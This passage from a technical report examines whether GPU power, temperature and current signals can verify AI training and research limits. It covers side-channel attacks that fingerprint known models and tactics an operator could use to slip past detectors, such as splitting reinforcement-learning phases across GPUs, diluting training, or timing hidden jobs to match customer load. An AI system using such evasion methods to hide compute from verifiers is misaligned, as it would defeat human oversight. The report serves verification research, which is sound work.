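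On a laptop GPU, a small translation model's power draw rose in steps. It drew about 6 W while its encoder read the whole input at once, then rose to about 20 W as its decoder wrote the translation one word at a time, with more text to process for each word. Models with more layers produced more steps and drew up to 30 W. An image classifier drew a steady 27.5 W.

The main tests used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, which ran each model repeatedly for two minutes. Larger models drew more power and heated the GPU faster. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded each model 100 times, trained a classifier on 80 of the recordings and tested it on the other 20.

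| Models | What the classifier identified | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of their own transformers | Number of attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) | 100% |
| The same nine, grouped by number of heads | Number of layers | 96–100% |
| Eight published language models | Which of four families the model belonged to | 89% |
| Four T5 models | Number of attention heads | 100% |
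| Eight published vision models | Which of four families the model belonged to | 85% |

The perfect scores show that the readings can identify a known model, because every model in the test was also in the training data. Working out the structure of an unknown model is much harder. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, but they also differ in size, so a classifier that recognises the model by its power draw gets the number of heads right without measuring it. In the standard design, the heads split a fixed number of values between them, so changing the number of heads barely changes the amount of arithmetic.

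The models were also small and fairly old. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and all the language models were translation-style encoder-decoder networks, unlike the decoder-only models behind most chatbots. None ran across several GPUs. Chaudhuri and colleagues also let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording. A spy on a busy server couldn't do this, though they argue that it wouldn't be necessary for a job that runs continuously.

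### What partitioning and confidential computing hide

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU into several instances, each with its own share of the compute units, memory and bandwidth. This prevents most of the competition for shared hardware that a spy program would measure. But the power and temperature sensors cover the whole card, so a customer with one instance can see the effect of a neighbour's work in the readings.

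Chaudhuri and colleagues simulated a shared GPU by running other programs beside the transformer. The classifier still identified the model's family 89% of the time on average, and heavy matrix multiplication in the background lowered its accuracy by only about four percentage points. The A40 they used doesn't support MIG, so the programs must have shared the GPU in some other way. The sensor would also measure the whole card on a partitioned H100, but nobody has shown that the attack works as well there.

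The partitions don't isolate instances completely. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes a way to pass messages between instances through a shared cache of memory addresses. One program must deliberately send the signal to the other, so this doesn't expose an unsuspecting neighbour. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites *Behind Bars*, a 2026 attack on MIG's cache partitioning, so the separation may be weaker than NVIDIA intended.

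Confidential computing doesn't hide a job's power draw. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that telemetry should be disabled in sensitive settings such as confidential computing and MIG, and that it was evaluating how much it could safely expose.

| Interface | What it revealed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | One layer's size, or the layers and their settings | Often only administrators on newer GPUs |
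| GPU program timer | Which of 20 known networks was training | Any user |
| Power and temperature | Which known transformer was running | Any user by default, though NVIDIA says they should be off for MIG and confidential computing |

A verifier who wants trustworthy readings would look to NVIDIA's confidential computing security features, but a GPU set up as NVIDIA recommends would not supply the readings in that mode. NVIDIA would have to offer a version in which only the verifier receives them.

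### Is NVML telemetry private?

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine NVML readings "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because the classifier never accesses the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or the batch size). This is accurate about the classifier's inputs, but someone who has the readings might still be able to work out some of the hyperparameters, and the main text of their paper includes no test of this.

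Chaudhuri and colleagues got their results from two of the same nine readings, and Tang and colleagues used a similar set.

| Study | Signal | Readings per second | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVML readings | 1 | Whether the GPU is training |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Power and temperature | 7 | Which known transformer is running |
| Tang and colleagues | Seven readings | About 9 | Which of 26 known networks is training |
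| Kim and colleagues | Length of the victim's turns | Roughly 200 | Which of 20 known networks is training |
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field of a power cable | About 47,000 | The exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 networks |

Researchers have shown that seven to nine readings a second are enough to identify a model from a list of known ones. They haven't shown this for one reading a second, but it seems likely. If the models differ mainly in average power, the number of readings matters more than the rate, and a verifier taking one a second would collect 3,600 in an hour, compared with 840 in each of Chaudhuri and colleagues' two-minute recordings. Tang and colleagues' best method used only variances and covariances, which don't depend on the order of the readings. O'Brien Weiss (2023), in *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs*, also predicted architectures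 from totals without a time series, although a GPU profile can be much more detailed than NVML data.

Rahman and Tajdari's design also supports this. They excluded absolute levels from the second forest partly to stop it memorising particular models, but the recordings still contain those levels.

Some information can be learned from the nine readings without an experiment. One of them is the amount of memory in use, which sets an upper limit on the model's size. A GPU with 20 GB in use can't hold more than 10 billion weights of two bytes each. The limit is loose, because the memory also holds other data and serving software often reserves more than it needs. In a large run with steps of 6 or 30 seconds, one reading a second is enough to measure the step time. The readings also show how many GPUs a run uses and for how many weeks, which a company may want to hide from competitors as much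 as its architecture.

Power readings taken once a second almost certainly can't reveal the order of the layers in an unfamiliar network. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about a millisecond in the forward pass, so each reading averages over many layers. Recovering an unfamiliar architecture also requires far more information than recognizing a known one. Choosing one of 26 networks takes about 5 bits, while specifying an arbitrary network of 100 layers, each one of five types, takes about 230.

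It is less clear whether the readings could reveal anything about the training data. *TranScope* (2026), which mainly studies ordinary processors, found that the power used for one inference differs depending on whether the input resembles the model's training data. An NVML reading on a busy server covers many requests at once, so an effect this small would probably be undetectable, but nobody has checked.

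The claim of privacy is roughly right for a company that fears someone will copy its unpublished design layer by layer. It is probably wrong for an operator that wants to hide which published model it runs, how large a model is, or how long a run took.

### Finer signals and the operator's secrets

The conflict worsens if the verifier wants better detection. Gargiulo and Kulp's test for diluted LoRA needed a probe on the power cable, and Maia and colleagues recovered layers with a much slower sensor in the same position. A verifier with the faster probe would have most of what someone would need to steal the architecture. Per-kernel counters are worse for the operator, because the *Wave* software uses them to check a model's size.

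One defense is to make the readings coarser. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested this on a spy program that used the amount of free GPU memory to identify which of 50 websites a browser was showing. Cutting the readings from about 16,000 a second to two a second still left 40% precision. Rounding memory use to the nearest 8 MB reduced precision to about 7%, and rounding to 4 MB while also limiting the rate reduced it to about 4%. They expected similar results for neural networks but did not test this. Rounding to 8 MB would hide almost nothing about the size of a model that fills tens of gigabytes.

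A current probe's output could be blurred more selectively. The power-dip test averages the signal over 20 ms, and the optimizer update lasts tens of milliseconds. If the layers in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings repeat about 150 times a second, as estimated earlier, each average covers about three layers. A sealed probe that released only these averages might show the update and hide most of the layers. But the full classifier also uses the signal's spectrum, which the probe would have to compute internally.

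In the strictest version, the readings would stay in a sealed device at the operator's site, which would run the classifier and report only whether the GPU was training. Rahman and Tajdari's design comes close, because secure boot would let a trusted classifier run on the operator's premises. Scher and Thiergart's data centre for repeating jobs follows the same principle.

A verdict is safe to release only if the operator knows how the device reaches it. A classifier that starts a new window every 15 seconds would send 5,760 answers a day. A dishonest verifier could write a classifier that answers a different question in each window, such as whether the model has more than 40 layers, and five well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one network out of 26. The operator would therefore want to inspect the classifier, but it could then use what it learned to disguise its workloads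 (a white-box disguise).

Reporting less often would limit this leak, since one verdict a day carries at most one bit. But it would also remove the pattern of flags that helps a verifier tell a persistent hidden run from an occasional false alarm. The device could check for that pattern itself and raise one alarm after enough evidence, as in the day-long test for a facility's power meter.

The verifier would then have an alarm but no data to investigate it with. The device could keep an encrypted copy of the readings that can be decrypted only if both sides consent, but an operator with something to hide would refuse. An honest operator with a valuable design might refuse too, so the agreement would have to say in advance when the operator must consent.

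## Which research activity chip signals can identify

A trusted device on every GPU that reported whether the GPU was training a model would greatly help a verifier check a limit on large training runs. An agreement about AI research would be harder to check, because the verifier would want to know how much research a company does and how much of it is done by AI systems.

Large training runs are a small part of research computing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other work. Epoch AI did not count "derisking" runs, the experiments that prepare for a final run, as final training. It based the estimate on media reports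 of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of training costs. It projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025.

The 10% share comes from one company in one year, so it may differ at other companies or in other years. The other 90% includes both training, such as scaling experiments, and inference, such as synthetic data generation, so a detector that recognises only training would miss the inference.

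| Research activity | What the GPU does | Closest test so far | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a large model | Repeats forward pass, backward pass and update, in step with thousands of other GPUs | NVML classifier on up to eight GPUs; simulated facility power | Any detector on a real run across many machines |
| Small training experiments | Repeats the same steps on one or a few GPUs | NVML classifier, current probe, signature check | Unusual training methods |
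| Fine-tuning | Repeats the same steps, with a much smaller update for LoRA | NVML classifier, current probe, signature check | Models too large for eight GPUs |
| Reinforcement learning | Generates text, then trains on it | Training that alternates with inference | Genuine reinforcement learning |
| Evaluation | Runs inference on a fixed set of questions | Repeated forward passes at a constant batch size | Telling evaluation from serving |
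| Synthetic data generation | Generates tokens for long periods | Ordinary language-model inference | Telling generated data from replies to customers |
| Research agents | Reads prompts and generates tokens | Ordinary language-model inference | Any recording of agents |

### Pre-training, experiments and fine-tuning

Pre-training builds a model from scratch on a large body of text. It should be the easiest activity to recognise, because it is long and regular and uses many GPUs. But the evidence for large runs consists of simulations by Kimpson and colleagues and single-machine recordings by Rahman and Tajdari.

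The evidence is stronger for small experiments because most of the test recordings resemble them. A probe or an NVML classifier on each GPU could probably find many of these experiments.

A company can make a lot of progress with small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop them. The compute required for the more demanding ones doubled each year, but the analysis suggests that compute limits alone would have only a limited effect on innovation. An agreement meant to slow research might therefore have to cover small runs. The verifier would then have to pick out the important runs from a very large number of others, even though a student's exercise and a test of a new optimizer for a frontier model could produce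 nearly the same signal.

Researchers also try new ways of training, so their jobs may not resemble the ones a classifier learned from. For honest researchers, the most relevant accuracy figure is probably the 97.6% average that Rahman and Tajdari report for unfamiliar workloads, but those were mostly standard programs. The disguised workloads they tested all used PyTorch, and they didn't test programs that replace its GPU kernels with custom ones, which researchers write for ordinary reasons such as speed.

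Fine-tuning is well represented in the recordings, but a detector can't easily tell it from pre-training. Full fine-tuning runs the same operations on the same model as pre-training, and differs mainly in starting from trained weights instead of random ones. A verifier would have to infer which it was from the number of GPUs and the length of the run.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The GPUs alternate between generating text and updating the weights.

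None of the three sets of recordings includes reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari sorted all 867 of their training runs into categories, none of which is reinforcement learning. The other two sets, from Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson, contain only variants of fine-tuning, some of them disguised.

The closest match is probably Kimpson's time-sharing, which the signature check detected in every episode he scored. If an operator declared only serving, the check might also catch the training phase of reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's online learning is similar too. Their classifier caught 57% of it when trained only on ordinary work and 100% when trained on other disguises.

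Those results may not carry over, because generation is slow and can take up most of a cycle. If a cycle lasted 60 seconds and ended in one brief update, only about 8% of five-second windows would contain the whole update. The rest would show generation or only part of the update. The cycle's frequency would also be about 0.017 Hz, far below the 0.3 Hz lower limit of the facility power tracker's search range.

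An operator can also put the two phases on different GPUs. The GPUs that generate text would then run only inference, so a detector on them would find no training. They would have to load new weights after each round of updates, which a server running a finished model does not need to do. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is about 16 GB each time, so regular bursts of incoming data might reveal the arrangement. Nobody has tested this either.

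### Evaluation and synthetic data

Evaluation means running a model on test questions to measure what it can do. Scoring multiple-choice answers may take only forward passes, like prefill, while longer answers require decode.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decoding, so they look more like evaluation than a chat service, and their classifier would probably label a similar evaluation job as inference. Some of Kimpson's fine-tuning runs paused to evaluate the model, but he counted only windows with a complete training step, so his detection rates don't show how the check would treat the evaluation periods.

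Synthetic data generation is inference whose output becomes training data for another model. An operator could run it on a GPU declared for serving, using the same model, software and batch size. The current would match the reference recordings, so the signature check would not raise an alarm.

An evaluation or data job might keep a GPU evenly loaded all day, while the load from customers' requests rises and falls. A verifier could look for that difference over several days. But companies also fill quiet hours with customers' offline jobs, and an operator that wanted to hide research could schedule it to follow customer demand.

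### Research agents and the question of purpose

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. On the GPU, each turn is a prefill followed by decode, and so is each reply from a customer's chatbot. If a server handles agents and customers at once, their requests may share a batch, and a sensor would record their combined power.

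AI companies already use many such agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's September 2026 news report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

That may not take many GPUs. If every agent were constantly generating text, and each eight-GPU server handled 32 requests at once, the agents would need about 940 servers, or 7,500 GPUs. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because agents spend time waiting for code to run and servers vary in how many requests they can handle. But a company with 100,000 GPUs serving customers could fit a workload of that size among them.

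A verifier could detect some of the training experiments that agents launch, but the GPU performs the same computation whether a person or an agent designed the experiment.

Anthropic therefore used different evidence to measure how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, Claude can do large portions of a task under close direction. These levels differ in who directs the work, which doesn't affect the GPU's power draw.

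The same problem arises with the purpose of the research. From outside, fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests looks the same as fine-tuning it to write better code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things, including the allocation of computing. Mint reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. Soni adds that when computing served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so even a company with full access to its own records needed a rule for classifying it.

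Research can also speed up without an unusual rise in training. METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, studied Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A verifier who tracked only training compute would probably have missed this acceleration.

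METR had extensive access inside Anthropic for this work, but it says that Anthropic redacted, before publication, most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely.

A verifier therefore faces a trade-off. The operator can't easily falsify a current probe's readings, but they don't show a workload's purpose. Job logs, messages and agents' transcripts do, but the operator controls them.

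### How many flags would be right

Many flags could be wrong even for the simpler question of whether a GPU is training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Suppose a verifier takes one window from each of 10,000 GPUs, of which 200 (2%) are training. The classifier would correctly flag about 198 of those and wrongly flag about 300 of the other 9,800, so only about 40% of its flags would be right.

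In general, if a share $\pi$ of the GPUs is training, the detection rate is $R$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

| GPUs that are training | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If 2% of GPUs are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, with no loss of detection, for 90% of flags to be right. Raising the classifier's threshold would lower the rate, but Rahman and Tajdari don't report how much more training the classifier would then miss.

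On a research cluster, where a large share of the GPUs may be training, most flags would be right but less informative, because the verifier would already expect training.

The figures are worse if the agreement permits some training. Suppose 180 of the 200 GPUs are running permitted experiments and 20 belong to a forbidden run. The classifier would still raise about 498 flags, but only 20 of them, or 4%, would point to a violation. The other correct flags would be for permitted research. The verifier would have to compare every flag with a list of declared jobs to find the 20.

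### Looking more than once

A verifier can reduce false alarms by taking several windows from each GPU and applying the three-of-five rule from Kimpson's monitor. If the classifier's errors were independent, an honest GPU would pass three or more bad windows in five only rarely. With a false-positive rate of $F = 0.0306$, the probability of a false alarm would be

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}F^k(1-F)^{5-k} \approx 0.00027.$$

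That would be about three false alarms among the 9,800 GPUs that are not training, instead of 300.

But errors within one run are correlated. A GPU usually runs the same job from one window to the next, so a job mislabeled in one window will probably be mislabeled in the next. In the worst case, the classifier mislabels the same 3.06% of GPUs in every window and never mislabels the rest, so extra windows from the same jobs don't improve accuracy.

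| Rule | Training GPUs flagged | Other GPUs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 198 | 300 | 40% |
| Three of five, independent errors | 200 | 3 | 99% |
| Three of five, same error every time | 198 | 300 | 40% |

Errors probably repeat to some extent across windows of the same workload, and there is evidence that they can repeat in every window. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers flagged every window of Kimpson's prefill as training. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% error rate could also come from misclassifying every window of about two of their 56 to 59 non-training workloads.

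A small change in an honest job can also affect many windows at once. The classifier that Kimpson trained on his own recordings gave a score of exactly zero to 98.8% of the declared windows used to set its threshold, so the threshold was also zero. It therefore flagged any window it had labelled as AI work if even one of its 500 trees classified the window as training. He warns that small differences in the declared work could change which windows it flags.

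Varying the conditions would help more than taking further windows from the same job. The verifier could return on another day or check another GPU that runs the same software. It could also compare the NVML classifier's result with a current probe's, although both might misclassify prefill as training. Once inspectors confirmed that a repeatedly flagged job was harmless, they could add its recordings to the permitted set.

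Misses can repeat as well, for example when an operator dilutes its training evenly.

### Looking for an unfamiliar model

Recovering a model's architecture might give a verifier another clue. If a company declares that it serves five models, but signals from a sensor near its GPUs indicate an architecture that matches none of them, the company may have built a new model.

Nobody appears to have tested whether chip signals can show that a model's architecture is unfamiliar. Attacks that choose from a list of known networks give the closest match, so they would need a way to report that none of them fits. The *Wave* software comes closest to using architecture for verification, but it checks a claim about a model's size and requires the operator's cooperation. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on models absent from its training data, but it identifies the type of work and succeeds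 when the choice of model makes little difference.

The signature check tests for anything unlike the declared work, so it might flag an unfamiliar model. But Kimpson used only one model, so it is unknown whether the check would detect an operator replacing one language model with another of similar size.

Researchers could run a first test on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, which include ten inference recordings for each of seventeen models. They could fit an outlier detector to sixteen of the models and check whether it flags the one left out. Thirteen of the models ran with batches of eight, three with batches of four and one with batches of two, so the detector might flag a model because of its unusual batch size rather than because the network is unfamiliar.

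The method would also miss many new models, because an operator can train new weights for an existing architecture. Horváth and colleagues found that different weights barely changed the signal on their small device. Changing the batch size or updating the serving software could also cause false alarms.

### What an alarm could justify

An alarm from any of these detectors is a reason to ask what a particular GPU was doing at a particular time. It doesn't prove a violation. It also doesn't prove that a new model exists, because Kimpson's check also flagged runs that discarded every update.

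If a classifier repeatedly flags training on GPUs declared for serving, the verifier could ask for the job's records, including the code, the number of GPUs and who or what launched it. The verifier could then repeat part of the job and compare the signals. If the operator can't produce matching records, the verifier would have grounds for the closer inspections that Baker and colleagues describe. For a facility-wide alarm, the verifier would first have to identify which job caused the rhythm.

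The same evidence would not be enough to conclude that the company was automating its research. To investigate that, the verifier would need people with access to records and staff. Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams', to monitor measurements such as its own.

Chip signals could help such evaluators check whether the records are complete. If a cluster's logs list only inference but a probe detects a week of training there, the logs are incomplete. The check would not work for research agents, because undeclared agents running on GPUs meant to serve customers would also produce inference, which is what the logs list.
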